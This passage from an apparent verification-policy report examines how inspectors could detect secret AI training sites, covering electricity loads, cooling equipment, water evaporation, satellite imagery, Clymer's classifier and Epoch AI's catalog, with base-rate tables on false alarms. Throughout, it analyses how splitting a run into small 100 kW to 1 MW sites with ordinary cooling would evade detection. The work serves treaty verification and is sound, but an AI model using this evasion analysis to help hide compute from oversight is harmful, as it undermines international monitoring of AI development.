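A verifier with only electricity records also has to consider buildings that aren't data centers. At 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and the largest hospital and university campuses. The EIA has also identified 137 US cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At 1 MW, the list includes hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kW, it includes many kinds of smaller businesses that have refrigeration or telephone equipment, or that never close.

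Some ordinary buildings resemble a training site more closely than others. A hospital runs all night but uses more power during the day, when its clinics and operating rooms are busy. A cold store's compressors work harder in hot weather and when trucks are loading. A paper mill can run steadily for weeks and then stop for maintenance. A telephone exchange is probably the hardest to distinguish from a training site, because it is full of electronic equipment that runs constantly and needs batteries and cooling, much like a small data center.

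A verifier can rule out many of these buildings without measuring anything. Hospitals have licenses, supermarkets have customers, and a paper mill receives truckloads of wood or pulp. That leaves the buildings whose declared business doesn't explain their electricity use, such as a warehouse with few deliveries and a constant load of 100 kW. But this can fail if the servers are inside a building with another genuine use. A 100 kW server room in a hospital that draws 1 MW would add only 10% to its load, and hospitals have good reasons to own servers.

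Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of millions of comparable US customers at 100 kW on the EIA's 2018 survey of commercial buildings, but the table they use counts buildings by floor area, not electricity use. A rough calculation suggests the number of steady 100 kW loads is much lower. Edwards (2026), in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, reports that 82 terawatt-hours (TWh) is about 1.8% of US annual electricity consumption, which implies a total of about 4,600 TWh, or an average of 520 GW. Commercial customers use roughly a third of that, or about 180 GW.

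The 180 GW of commercial electricity would be enough for 1.8 million customers at 100 kW each if no other business used any. The real number must be far smaller, because much of the 180 GW goes to larger buildings, smaller ones, and offices and shops that close at night. Even 200,000 steady loads of about 100 kW would take 20 GW, a ninth of all commercial electricity. So "millions" is too high, but Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion still holds, since there could easily be several times as many such loads in the United States as there are data centers in the world. At 25 kW each, the 180 GW would be enough for about 7 million customers.

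### Lawful data centers that do several kinds of work

In a lawful data center, the verifier already knows the building, the owner and the load, and only has to find out what the servers are doing. Electricity and heat reveal little about this. Pilz and Heim found that data centers used only for AI training were uncommon. A company's AI cluster often occupied part of a larger facility, and the chips that trained a model typically also served its users. An observer who didn't know which chips were installed would struggle to tell an AI cluster from a general-purpose one.

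A large training run spread across existing lawful data centers could cause little visible change. Edwards describes a Harvard-led study that used satellite images to identify 403 hyperscale data centers in the United States. In its central scenario, they used 82 TWh in a year, an average of 9.4 GW in total, or 23 MW each. The 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s draws 45 MW. Divided equally among the 403 data centers, it would add about 110 kW to each, or 0.5% of the average load. If the training replaced other work on the same chips, the load might not rise at all.

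The owner of the building may not know what the servers are doing either. Colocation data centers make up 54% of those that reported to the European Commission. Their operators provide space, power and cooling, but often have no access to performance data from their customers' servers, and contracts may forbid them to share the data they do have. Hyperscale companies also lease about 40% of their data center capacity, according to Synergy Research Group.

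A landlord can still be a useful source, because it usually has a power reading for each tenant for billing. An inspector could use those readings to find a tenant drawing a constant 1 MW in a 20 MW building, which the utility's meter would not show separately. To find out whether that tenant is training a model, the inspector would need the tenant's own records or measurements close to the chips.

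These inquiries are becoming somewhat easier as computing capacity shifts to the hyperscale companies. Companies' own server rooms and data centers held 56% of the world's capacity in 2018 and hold 32% now. Synergy expects their share to fall to 19% by 2031, and the hyperscale companies' share to grow from 48% to 67% over the next few years. A regulator could then cover two-thirds of all lawful capacity through a fairly small group of companies, most of which already keep detailed records of who uses their computers. The remaining third would still include thousands of small facilities.

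### How rare sites produce false alarms

The counts matter because even a good test gives mostly wrong answers when the thing it looks for is rare. The base rate is the share of candidates that are really what the search is for. Suppose that *r* of *n* candidates are secret training sites, and that a test flags a fraction *s* of those and a fraction *f* of the others. The share of flagged candidates that are real is

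*r* × *s* / [*r* × *s* + (*n* − *r*) × *f*]

Pilz and Heim's range for the number of data centers above 0.1 MW tops out at 30,000. If 100 of those were secret sites, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 secret sites and 1,495 others. Fewer than 6% of the 1,585 flags would be correct, and the test would miss ten secret sites.

The table applies the same test to other searches. It assumes 2,000 data centers above 10 MW, to allow for growth since 2023, and 200,000 steady loads of around 100 kW in the United States. Both are round numbers for illustration. The rows for the 45 MW run use the number of sites it would need at each site size if splitting it caused no losses.

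| Candidates | Secret sites | Secret sites flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW | 100 | 90 | 1,495 | 5.7% |
| 2,000 data centers above 10 MW | 100 | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| 2,000 data centers above 10 MW | 5 (the 45 MW run) | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% |
| 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW | 450 (the 45 MW run) | 405 | 1,478 | 22% |
| 200,000 steady loads of about 100 kW | 450 (the 45 MW run) | 405 | 9,978 | 3.9% |

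The second row's better result depends on there being a hundred secret sites of 10 MW, which would together draw a gigawatt, over 20 times as much as the 45 MW run. When the search at 10 MW is for the 45 MW run, only about 4% of the flags are correct. Looking for large sites has the advantage of producing a short list. Inspectors could visit all 104 or so flagged data centers in the third row within a few months, while in the last row they would have to visit more than 10,000 buildings.

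Splitting the run across more secret sites by itself raises the base rate, which is why the fourth row looks better than the third. The benefit disappears if the verifier has only electricity records and must treat every steady load as a candidate. From the third row to the last, the number of secret sites grows 90-fold but the number of candidates grows 100-fold, so the share of real flags falls slightly. Finding even one of the 450 secret sites could still be valuable if it led investigators to the others.

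A lower false-alarm rate would help more than a higher detection rate. In the first example, catching every secret site would raise the share of flags that are real only from 5.7% to 6.3%. For half the flags to be real, the test would have to flag no more than 0.3% of innocent candidates, a 17-fold reduction.

A verifier also can't tell from the number of flags whether there are any secret sites. If none of the 30,000 candidates were secret sites, the test would still flag 1,500. The 85 extra flags in the first example could come from 100 secret sites, or from a test whose true false-alarm rate is 5.3% rather than 5%. A verifier would have to measure that rate very precisely, on buildings known not to be secret sites, before drawing any conclusion from the total.

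Chip records put a loose upper limit on the base rate of secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If each performed like an H100, these chips could fill 11,000 to 15,000 sites of 100 kW. Most of them probably belong to lawful owners who don't appear in public records, so the number of secret sites could be anywhere from zero to a small fraction of that.

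### Growth in small AI facilities

So far the innocent candidates have mostly been buildings that do no AI work, but this is changing as more companies install AI chips. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) counts 696 data centers run by neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and forecasts 2,247 by 2035, growth of about 14% a year. ABI Research's *Number of Colocation Data Centers by Region, 2026-2035* (2026) forecasts slower growth in colocation data centers, which can also house AI servers, from 3,874 to 5,157.

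Companies are also putting AI chips in their own buildings. Synergy reports that capacity on companies' own premises is growing again after years of barely growing, partly because of generative AI. Data center growth also extends beyond rich countries with large technology industries. The Internet Society reports that the number of registered data centers has at least doubled in 40 countries, mostly in Asia and Africa, since July 2020. Mexico went from 14 to 54 and Tanzania from 4 to 15.

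None of these figures separates AI facilities of 1 MW or less from larger ones, so they can't show how quickly companies are adding small sites for inference (running finished models for users), whether next to substations or inside existing buildings. Small AI sites are probably becoming more common, given the growth in neoclouds and in companies' own AI servers, but the rate is unknown. The EIA survey would not measure that rate because of its 1 MW threshold.

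Lawful AI sites are harder for a verifier to rule out than supermarkets. Better measurements can eventually rule out a supermarket, but they will only confirm that a lawful AI site contains AI chips. Suppose a region had 100 secret training sites and 700 lawful AI sites of similar size, where 700 is about the number of neocloud data centers today. A test that identified AI computing perfectly would flag all 800, and one in eight would be secret. With 2,247 lawful sites, one in 23 flagged sites would be secret.

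A register of lawful AI sites would let the verifier remove them from the list, but it would have to include sites as small as the ones the verifier is looking for. Under the MIRI draft treaty, that means every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. As more small businesses buy AI servers, more owners will have to register, and unregistered sites will more often belong to someone who didn't know about the rule.

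## Cooling equipment, water use and visible heat rejection at small sites

After searching electricity records, a verifier can still have thousands of candidate buildings that draw a steady load. Each building has to release that power as heat, usually through equipment on the roof or beside the wall that is visible from outside. A 10 MW site needs large, distinctive cooling equipment, while a 100 kW site can use the same air conditioners as a shop.

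### How heat leaves the building

In most server rooms, fans blow air over the chips, and air conditioners take the heat out of the air. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes a typical large system, in which the air conditioners pass the heat to a loop of chilled water that carries it out of the room.

The newest AI racks are too power-dense to cool with air alone. A GB200 rack takes up about half a square meter of floor, according to Epoch AI, but uses more than ten times the 10 kW that is common for racks in other data centers. Operators of AI racks therefore pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, and the liquid passes its heat to the building's water. Air still has to remove about 20% or more of the heat from such racks (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*), so a liquid-cooled site also needs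 some air conditioning.

An outside observer sees only the last stage of cooling, where the heat passes to the atmosphere. Cooling towers release heat by spraying warm water over a filling material and drawing air across it, so that some of the water evaporates. Sandia Labs (2023) calls them the most common heat-rejection devices in data centers, with the greatest capacity for their area and the highest water use. A tower often works with a water-cooled chiller, a refrigeration machine inside the building that moves heat from the chilled water to the tower's water. From above, a large tower looks like a box with one or two very wide fans. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and each tower can release about 30 MW. In cold weather, the moist air from a tower can form a visible plume.

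An air-cooled chiller has its refrigeration machinery outdoors and uses fans to pull air over hot coils. It is a long box on a concrete pad or a roof, with a cooling capacity of a few hundred tons, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW, so a 300-ton chiller can remove roughly 1 MW of heat. The chillers at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's data center in Texas, have 24 fans each.

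Dry coolers look similar from above but have no refrigeration. Their fans blow outside air over pipes of warm liquid, which cools the liquid only while it is warmer than the air. Liquid-cooled servers tolerate warmer coolant than air-cooled ones, so they can rely on dry coolers for more of the year. Some operators add evaporative cooling on the hottest days.

A packaged air conditioner holds the whole refrigeration system in one box, usually on the roof, and commonly removes tens of kilowatts of heat. VertPro's *How to Identify Cooling Type* (2023), a short guide to reading overhead views of buildings, recommends identifying chillers by large fans and packaged units by small fans. It associates chillers with offices and shops larger than about 14,000 m², and packaged units with smaller ones.

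### Equipment at each site size

Koopmanschap and Barten use vendors' designs and US building surveys to work out which cooling equipment an observer would probably see at each site size, and how unusual that equipment would be.

| Site power | Likely equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers: 43% of buildings above about 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
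| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of any type: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners or similar units | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

The figures for towers come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024), which reports on a 2018 survey. The agency left tower information out of its building-level data because a visible tower could help someone identify the building in a record. This decision gives some official support to the idea that towers are distinctive.

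Only a small percentage of smaller commercial buildings have cooling towers, but that is still a large number of buildings. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Table B4. Census region and division, number of buildings, 2018* (2021) lists about 5.9 million commercial buildings, of which only 49,000 are in the largest size classes. If 43% of those and 3% of the others have a tower, that is about 21,000 large buildings and 175,000 smaller ones. A verifier who flagged every smaller building with a tower would therefore have far too many candidates. Most of those buildings probably have only one or two small towers, so a row of large towers beside a small building is the useful clue at 10 MW.

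Koopmanschap and Barten cite industry sources that consider this class of equipment economical only above 5 to 10 MW. This can't be a strict limit for all towers, since many of the 175,000 buildings must need much less cooling. A 1 MW training site could have a tower, although the vendors' designs for that size use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. About 202,000 US commercial buildings have a central chiller of some kind.

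At 100 kW, the whole site can fit in a 12-meter container. The cooling manufacturer Vertiv sells such a container with two to six indoor cooling units, which release heat through outdoor condensers shaped like ordinary commercial ones. About 2.6 million US buildings have packaged units, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site of this size has no distinctive external feature. A 25 kW site needs only about seven tons of cooling, which a single small rooftop unit can provide.

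### Estimating power from fans

Once analysts know that a building is a data center, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that Epoch focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation. The group collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the area it covers. Analysts identify the type of equipment in a satellite image, count the units and their fans, and calculate

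computer power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total site power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak PUE is facility overhead calculated from power capacity instead of average use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

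The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for the seven towers in Omaha. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion of 3 gallons per minute for each cooling-tower ton, and 4.396 kW per ton.

Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. The group thinks 80% of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model partly to fit the comparison cases, so errors at new sites could be larger.

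An error of a factor of two matters little when distinguishing a 10 MW site from a 100 MW one, but more near a treaty threshold. If a site's draw is estimated at 1 MW, the true figure could be 0.5 to 2 MW, or about 340 to 1,900 H100-equivalents, so the estimate would not show whether the site was above Aguirre's proposed licensing threshold of 1,000.

Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside. Each of these data centers can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, but Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks get denser.

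The method fails with generic equipment because its formula for converting cooling into computer power assumes that computers produce the heat. For a supermarket with 100 kW of rooftop cooling, it would estimate the power of servers the store doesn't have. The formula also measures cooling capacity rather than use. A single photograph could look the same for an office roof, where the air conditioners may be off all night, and a training site's roof, where they would be running.

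Cooling equipment is also harder to count at small sites. Epoch AI prefers images with pixels of 30 cm or less for counting the fans on large units. At 30 cm per pixel, a fan 80 cm across is less than three pixels wide. Even a correct count might not help much, since Vertiv's container can have two to six cooling units.

### Cooling relative to floor area

Cooling capacity per square meter of floor is a better clue that a building is a data center than the type of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor area of a 10 MW facility at roughly 2,000 m², or 5 kW of heat per square meter. A common rule of thumb for offices is about 100 W of cooling per square meter, so an office building with 10 MW of cooling would have about 100,000 m² of floor, 50 times as much as the data center.

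This difference remains when a developer divides a run among smaller sites, because the racks are just as dense. A 12-meter container has about 29 m² of floor, so a 100 kW load is about 3.4 kW per square meter, or 34 times the office figure. The air conditioners are ordinary, but they would normally serve about 1,000 m² of offices. Even if an analyst overestimated their capacity by a factor of two, the container would still have 17 times as much cooling as an office of its size.

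The United States has about 4.2 million commercial buildings with less than 930 m² (10,000 square feet) of floor space. If one in a thousand has ten times the normal cooling for reasons unrelated to AI training, such as telephone equipment, cold storage, or a cooling plant that serves the building next door, a search for such cooling would flag about 4,200 of these unrelated buildings. If it also flagged all 450 sites of a 45 MW run, about one flag in ten would be correct. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

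The calculation also assumes that each site has a small building to itself. A 5,000 m² office would have about 500 kW of cooling by the same rule of thumb. A 100 kW server room would add only 20% to that, well within the error of an estimate based on fans. Lawful server rooms are also common. The Energy Information Administration's survey found about 116,000 commercial buildings with a data center and 1.2 million with a server closet.

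Floor area can also be uncertain, because an overhead photograph shows a building's outline but not its number of floors. A four-story office could therefore seem to have four times as much cooling per square meter as it really does. Property records or a side view would correct this. An analyst also needs to determine whether a group of air conditioners serves one tenant or a whole shopping center.

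A verifier with electricity records might learn the most by comparing a site's load with its floor area and cooling capacity. A warehouse that draws a constant 100 kW but has only enough cooling for a small office probably uses the electricity for something other than servers. A warehouse with the same load, enough cooling for 100 kW and no cold storage is worth visiting.

### How much water a site evaporates

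Water use offers another way to estimate heat, at least at sites with cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 megajoules (MJ). Since 1 kWh is 3.6 MJ, each kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates

3.6 / 2.45 = 1.47 kilograms

or about 1.5 liters. A 10 MW site releases 240,000 kWh of heat a day, so it would evaporate about 350 m³. A 100 kW site would evaporate 3.5 m³.

EPA's *Water Efficiency Management Guide* (2017) gives 1.8 gallons (6.8 liters) of water per ton-hour of cooling. A ton-hour removes 3.5 kWh of heat from the building, but the chiller's compressor adds more, so the tower has to release about 4.4 kWh. That works out to 1.55 liters per kWh of heat released, within about 5% of the calculated figure.

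A tower takes in more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the concentrated water and replace it, a process engineers call blowdown. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* gives the balance:

make-up water = evaporation + blowdown + drift

Drift is the small amount that escapes as droplets. The ratio of make-up water to blowdown is the number of "cycles of concentration", *c*. If drift is negligible,

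make-up water = evaporation × *c* / (*c* − 1)

Many towers run at two to four cycles of concentration. A tower takes in twice as much water as it evaporates at two cycles, and a third more than it evaporates at four. Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they take in, which corresponds to four cycles. The table uses that estimate and a figure of about 1.1 m³ a day for an American household's water use.

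| Site heat | Evaporation per day | Make-up water per day | Households with the same water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 350 m³ | 470 m³ | 430 |
| 1 MW | 35 m³ | 47 m³ | 43 |
| 100 kW | 3.5 m³ | 4.7 m³ | 4 |
| 25 kW | 0.9 m³ | 1.2 m³ | 1 |

A 10 MW site that relied on cooling towers could be a major water customer for a small town. Han and colleagues describe a data center that asked for about 380 m³ a day. To supply it, the utility needed a new pump station and other upgrades that reportedly cost $5.4 million. A 100 kW site would not attract such attention from a utility. Tower water use is also normal in commercial buildings, where it averages 28% of the total, according to the US General Services Administration's *Alternative Water Treatment for Cooling Towers* (2025).

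### What water records can show

Most data centers use less water than this calculation suggests. Han and colleagues collected figures for 12 large American operators and found that they consumed between 0.06 and 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour used by their computers. The average was 0.55 for the hyperscale companies and 0.65 for the colocation companies. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, gives a range of 0.1 to 9.0 for individual sites and a US average of 0.36 in 2023. The highest value is hard to explain by cooling alone, since even a site with an overhead of 1.5 and a tower at two cycles would take in only about 4.4 liters per kilowatt-hour.

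The averages are low because many sites need little or no evaporation for much of the year. A 10 MW site with an overhead of 1.35 that used the average of 0.36 liters would consume about 64 m³ a day, less than a fifth of the 350 m³ in the table. An analyst who knows how much of the water evaporates can therefore use water records to calculate a minimum for a site's heat, but cannot reliably estimate the total from them.

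Some utilities may have a direct record of evaporation. The Department of Energy advises operators to ask for a sewer credit, which reduces their sewer charges for water that never reaches the drain. The utility can calculate the credit by subtracting metered blowdown from metered make-up water. A credit for 350 m³ a day would imply about 10 MW of heat. The credit for a 100 kW training site would not stand out, because an office building's cooling tower releasing 500 kW for ten hours evaporates about twice as much water as the site does in a day.

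The seasonal pattern of a site's water use may be more informative than the amount. An office has less heat to remove in winter, but a training site produces about as much as in summer. Han and colleagues cite a data center in Phoenix with cooling towers and a nearly constant computing load, where water use per kilowatt-hour in the peak month was only 1.46 times the average. A cooling tower sized for an office that still evaporates a lot of water in January is therefore suspicious, though a hospital or factory might also have one.

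Sites that evaporate water only in hot weather show the opposite pattern. At a hyperscale data center in Iowa, water use in the peak month was 4.3 times the average. A planned AI data center in Wisconsin is expected to need water for at most 480 hours a year, and its requested daily capacity is about 30 times its average use. Such a site's monthly water bills could look like those of an office with a large summer cooling load.

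A verifier would also need cooperation from more suppliers to search water records than electricity records. Han and colleagues count about 50,000 community water systems in the United States, compared with roughly 3,000 power utilities.

### Sites that use almost no water

A site with dry coolers or air-cooled chillers can release all its heat without evaporating water. But "air-cooled" can be misleading, because it may refer only to the server room. Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* notes that a data hall cooled by air may still depend on cooling towers elsewhere in the system.

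Hybrid systems fall between dry coolers and evaporative towers in water use. NLR, the US national laboratory formerly called NREL, placed an advanced dry cooler ahead of its data center's cooling towers and cut annual cooling water use by more than half. The Department of Energy reports that the data center uses 0.7 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, and that its total energy use is only 1.06 times the energy used for computing.

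Cooling without evaporation takes more electricity. According to company disclosures cited by Han and colleagues, water-cooled data centers use 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference over a whole year can be much smaller. In Nevada, a data center with mostly dry cooling had an annual overhead ratio 6.4% to 10.2% higher than that of another of the company's sites, which relied heavily on evaporation. An increase of that size would be hard to recognize on a power bill for anyone who didn't know the computing load.

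Dividing a run can therefore reduce its total water use as well as the amount at each site. The 45 MW run would evaporate about 1,600 m³ of water a day in one building with cooling towers, but could use almost none if it were split across 45 sites of 1 MW with air-cooled chillers. Total electricity use and heat would be slightly higher, at about 48 to 50 MW if the Nevada difference applied. Low water use is no evidence against training at a small site. Operators may also choose dry cooling because the local water system has no spare capacity.

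### Noise and vibration

Cooling fans and compressors also make noise and vibrations. A training site's equipment would run through winter nights, when most shops and offices need little cooling. But refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges would sound much the same as a training site, and the sensors have to be close to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat sound and vibration as ways to confirm a suspected site, not to search for unknown ones. Ground vibration could be most useful for an underground site, where there may be no building or cooling equipment for a satellite to photograph.

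## Finding small sites in visible-light satellite images

An analyst has to choose a building before examining the cooling equipment on its roof. If a tip or an address points to one building, the analyst only has to confirm that it could be a data center. Without a lead, the analyst has to search a whole territory, and smaller sites mean more buildings to check and less to see on each one.

Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem finding undeclared sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each case, others discovered the weapons program behind the facilities, or the state gave it up, before it produced a weapon.

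### Confirming a site and searching a territory

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* describes the easier task of checking listed addresses for large data centers. The researchers mapped each address from a commercial list, matched it to a building outline, and used satellite and aerial images to check that the building could reasonably be a hyperscale data center. Standard designs, often repeated across a campus, helped them judge. Some addresses could still be out of date or belong to another building on the campus, and the newest data centers might not be in the images yet.

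Epoch AI sometimes starts its search for a data center knowing only the city or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land in satellite images of the area. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. This search worked because the site was huge and Amazon reuses its designs. A small site in a rented warehouse would not stand out by its size or its design.

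Searching a whole country is expensive but possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives commercial prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all US land once would cost about $140 million. Urban areas cover about 3% of that land, so imaging them alone would cost about $4 million. A government with its own satellites may already have the images.

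Looking at the pictures takes longer than collecting them. At one minute per building, checking the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States would take about 98,000 hours, or 50 years of one person's work. A large intelligence agency could do that, but even an hour per building may not be enough to recognize a small site. At 30 cm per pixel, a 12-meter container with a 100 kW site inside would be about 40 pixels long and 8 wide. An analyst could recognize the container but couldn't tell that it held servers.

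Software can automate part of the search. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used machine learning to map commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide. This required a large set of labeled examples, terabytes of images, and a second model to filter out false positives. Solar panels and turbines are easier to detect than data centers because they have to be outdoors and look much the same everywhere. A data center's important equipment is indoors, and what is outside varies between companies and countries.

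Partly for this reason, the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding even hyperscale data centers from scratch, and calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". Scher and Thiergart write that images are also unlikely to show which data centers are used for AI.

### Clymer's classifier

Automated detection is slightly past the conceptual stage. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

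Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. If a classifier finds a fraction *p* of all small sites, its chance of missing four out of four is

(1 − *p*)⁴

A classifier that found a quarter of small sites would miss all four 32% of the time, and one that found half would miss them all 6% of the time. Clymer's results therefore make a high detection rate below 10 MW unlikely but are compatible with a moderate one. A classifier that found a quarter of small sites could still be very useful to a verifier who needed to find only one site of a split run.

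The sample also includes no data center between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. The ten sites sharing the 45 MW run would fall within it, and Clymer's results don't show whether the classifier could find them.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in the sample or the number of other buildings the classifier wrongly flagged. A program that flagged every large building would find every large data center too.

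Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and isn't a lower limit on what others could detect. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. They still rate satellites as effective at 10,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 1,000, and aircraft as partly effective at 1,000. Their separate argument that cooling equipment becomes more ordinary as sites get smaller supports these ratings better than the 10 MW figure does.

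Researchers could test a far better sample than four data centers without much difficulty if the European Commission agreed to share the addresses of the 643 data centers below 10 MW that reported their size to it. They would also need to test several thousand ordinary buildings of similar size to measure false alarms.

### What Epoch AI's catalog covers

Epoch AI's catalog is the largest public effort to locate AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the catalog covered 13 large US sites at launch. These sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by then, which Epoch AI gives as about 15%. The catalog now lists 96 sites, and as of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

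Epoch AI leaves out many sites on purpose, so neither percentage measures how often a search succeeds. It prioritizes the largest sites but accepts smaller ones outside the United States for global balance. With some exceptions, it includes only data centers that began operating in 2024 or later. It adds planned sites only if construction has started and completion seems likely. An AI data center from 2022 could therefore be missing even if its address is public.

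Other sites are missing because Epoch AI doesn't know about them. Its analysts usually learn of a site from company announcements, news, social media or existing databases, then use images to study it. They come across some sites in the images, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centers they noticed while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio. But Epoch AI expects to miss obscure sites that no source mentions, and warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

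The 46% figure alone isn't enough to determine how much of the missing 54% belongs to each group. Coverage tripled in 13 months as the number of sites grew from 13 to 96, which suggests that much of the original gap came from sites Epoch AI could find once it looked for them. To measure how many it can't find, Epoch AI would have to choose a region, try to list every site there above a minimum size, and compare its list with an independent one, such as the utility's.

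The coverage percentage measures computing capacity, not the number of sites, so a catalog that covered 99% of the world's AI computing could still miss every site in the 10²⁶ FLOP example. That run uses 29,000 H100s, about 0.2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in the 2025 total. The sites in Epoch AI's catalog are also much larger than the small sites considered here, with an average capacity of about 200 MW.

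### What construction reveals at Ajman and Memphis

Building a large data center changes the landscape for months or years. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene takes about two years, a few thousand construction workers and more land than 450 soccer fields to build, according to Epoch AI. The Federation of American Scientists followed a smaller project in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where Khazna planned a 100 MW data center with 20 halls and a 100,000 m² footprint.

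An image of the site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Nothing in it indicated a data center, and a housing development was under construction nearby. A free image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites on October 14 showed the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground. Khazna announced the next day that it had broken ground.

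The images also cast doubt on Khazna's claim in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days before the claim showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

Sentinel-2 pixels are 10 meters across, so the planned building would cover about 1,000 of them. A new 1 MW building with the same power per square meter would cover ten pixels, and a 100 kW building would cover one. Analysts can buy sharper images, but they would first need a reason to look at that site.

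The Federation of American Scientists examined xAI's Colossus in Memphis after it was running. The analyst identified three substations from their gray concrete lots, steel frames and transformers. A map published by the local utility listed one substation's planned capacity as 150 MW. Another was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. The estimate was good, but it depended on a published figure for a similar substation next door. Substations can also mislead an analyst, since one beside a data center may serve other customers, and in the Emirates they are often indoors.

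Generators were the most revealing equipment at Colossus. Authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a specially arranged flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Everyone involved already knew where the site was, so this case shows that images can confirm what equipment is at a known site, but not that they can find an unknown one.

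### Equipment in an existing building

xAI put Colossus in a former appliance factory, so the main building gave little away. The analyst recognized the site from the substations, turbines and cooling equipment around it. At hundreds of megawatts, a conversion still needs a great deal of new equipment outdoors. Smaller conversions need much less, as these rough estimates show.

| New outdoor equipment | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW |
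|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Dedicated line, probably a small substation | One transformer, which may already be there | Usually none |
| Cooling | About ten 300-ton chillers, or cooling towers | One or two chillers | A few ordinary air conditioners |
| Backup generators, if any | Four or five large units | One unit about the size of a shipping container | One unit about the size of a car |

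None of these conversions requires cleared land, foundations or a steel frame, which are the easiest things to see from orbit. Some methods of measuring construction would therefore miss them. For example, Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* uses Sentinel-2 images to measure the vegetation that construction removes, but a company that moves servers into a warehouse with a paved yard doesn't remove any vegetation.

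An existing building also hides the layout inside, because its roof is already on when the conversion starts. The Federation of American Scientists notes that pictures taken before the roof goes on can show how a company plans to arrange the racks, and so help analysts estimate capacity.

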